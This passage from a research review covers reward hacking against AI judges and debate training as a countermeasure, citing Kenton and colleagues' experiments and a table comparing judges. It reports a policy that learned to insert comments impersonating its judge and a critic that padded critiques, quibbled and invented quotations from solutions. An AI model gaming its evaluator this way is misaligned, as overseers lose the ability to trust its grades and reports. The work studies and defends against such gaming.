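| Training judge | Agreement on a fixed test | Policy also earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained only on scores | 85.1 | No |
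| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes, partly by deception |

The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. Liu and colleagues also found that policies generally did better when the judge reasoned longer. But gpt-oss-120b graded these policies too, so their higher grades could reflect better answers or better deception.

A person reading one of these outputs would quickly notice that the essay is missing, so developers should read some of the policy's outputs even when several judges agree. This works less well for a long proof, where a policy could fool a judge with a gap that a human reader might also miss.

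### Training a critic alongside the policy

If a judge misses faults, another model could point them out. In debate training, one model writes an answer, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge decides who wins. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when judging models trained to debate. Their accuracy did not improve when models were trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

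Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also reduces reward hacking. They trained a policy, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on contest problems with known answers, and used the answers only to measure the results. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy soon surpassed it. The experiment therefore covers the case where the judge is clearly weaker than the policy, which Wang's comparison of judges and policies left open.

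The same model played the solver and the critic. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In a comparison run, the judge read only the solution.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell as the reward rose. With a critic, the policy didn't learn to insert these comments, the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before, and the policy largely kept its gains.

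| Training | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the checking program, though this was an improvement of only about 2 points. Its greater benefit was that accuracy didn't collapse later in training. This matters on tasks without known answers, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

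Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A comparison run with the same slower training would show how much of the benefit came from the critic. They did find in preliminary experiments that critics that weren't trained alongside the policy gave no improvement.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems and rarely conceded, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly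 made up for the weaker judge.

A critic can correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the known answers. A critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests debate without training, reports that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

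The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was valid. A critic could find a faulty step and still lose, because the answer could still be right. Debate might therefore work better for proofs, where one fatal error is enough to reject the proof and the judge can check the disputed step. For essays or medical advice, the critic may have no such error to point to, and the judge could find it harder to tell a persuasive quibble from a serious objection.
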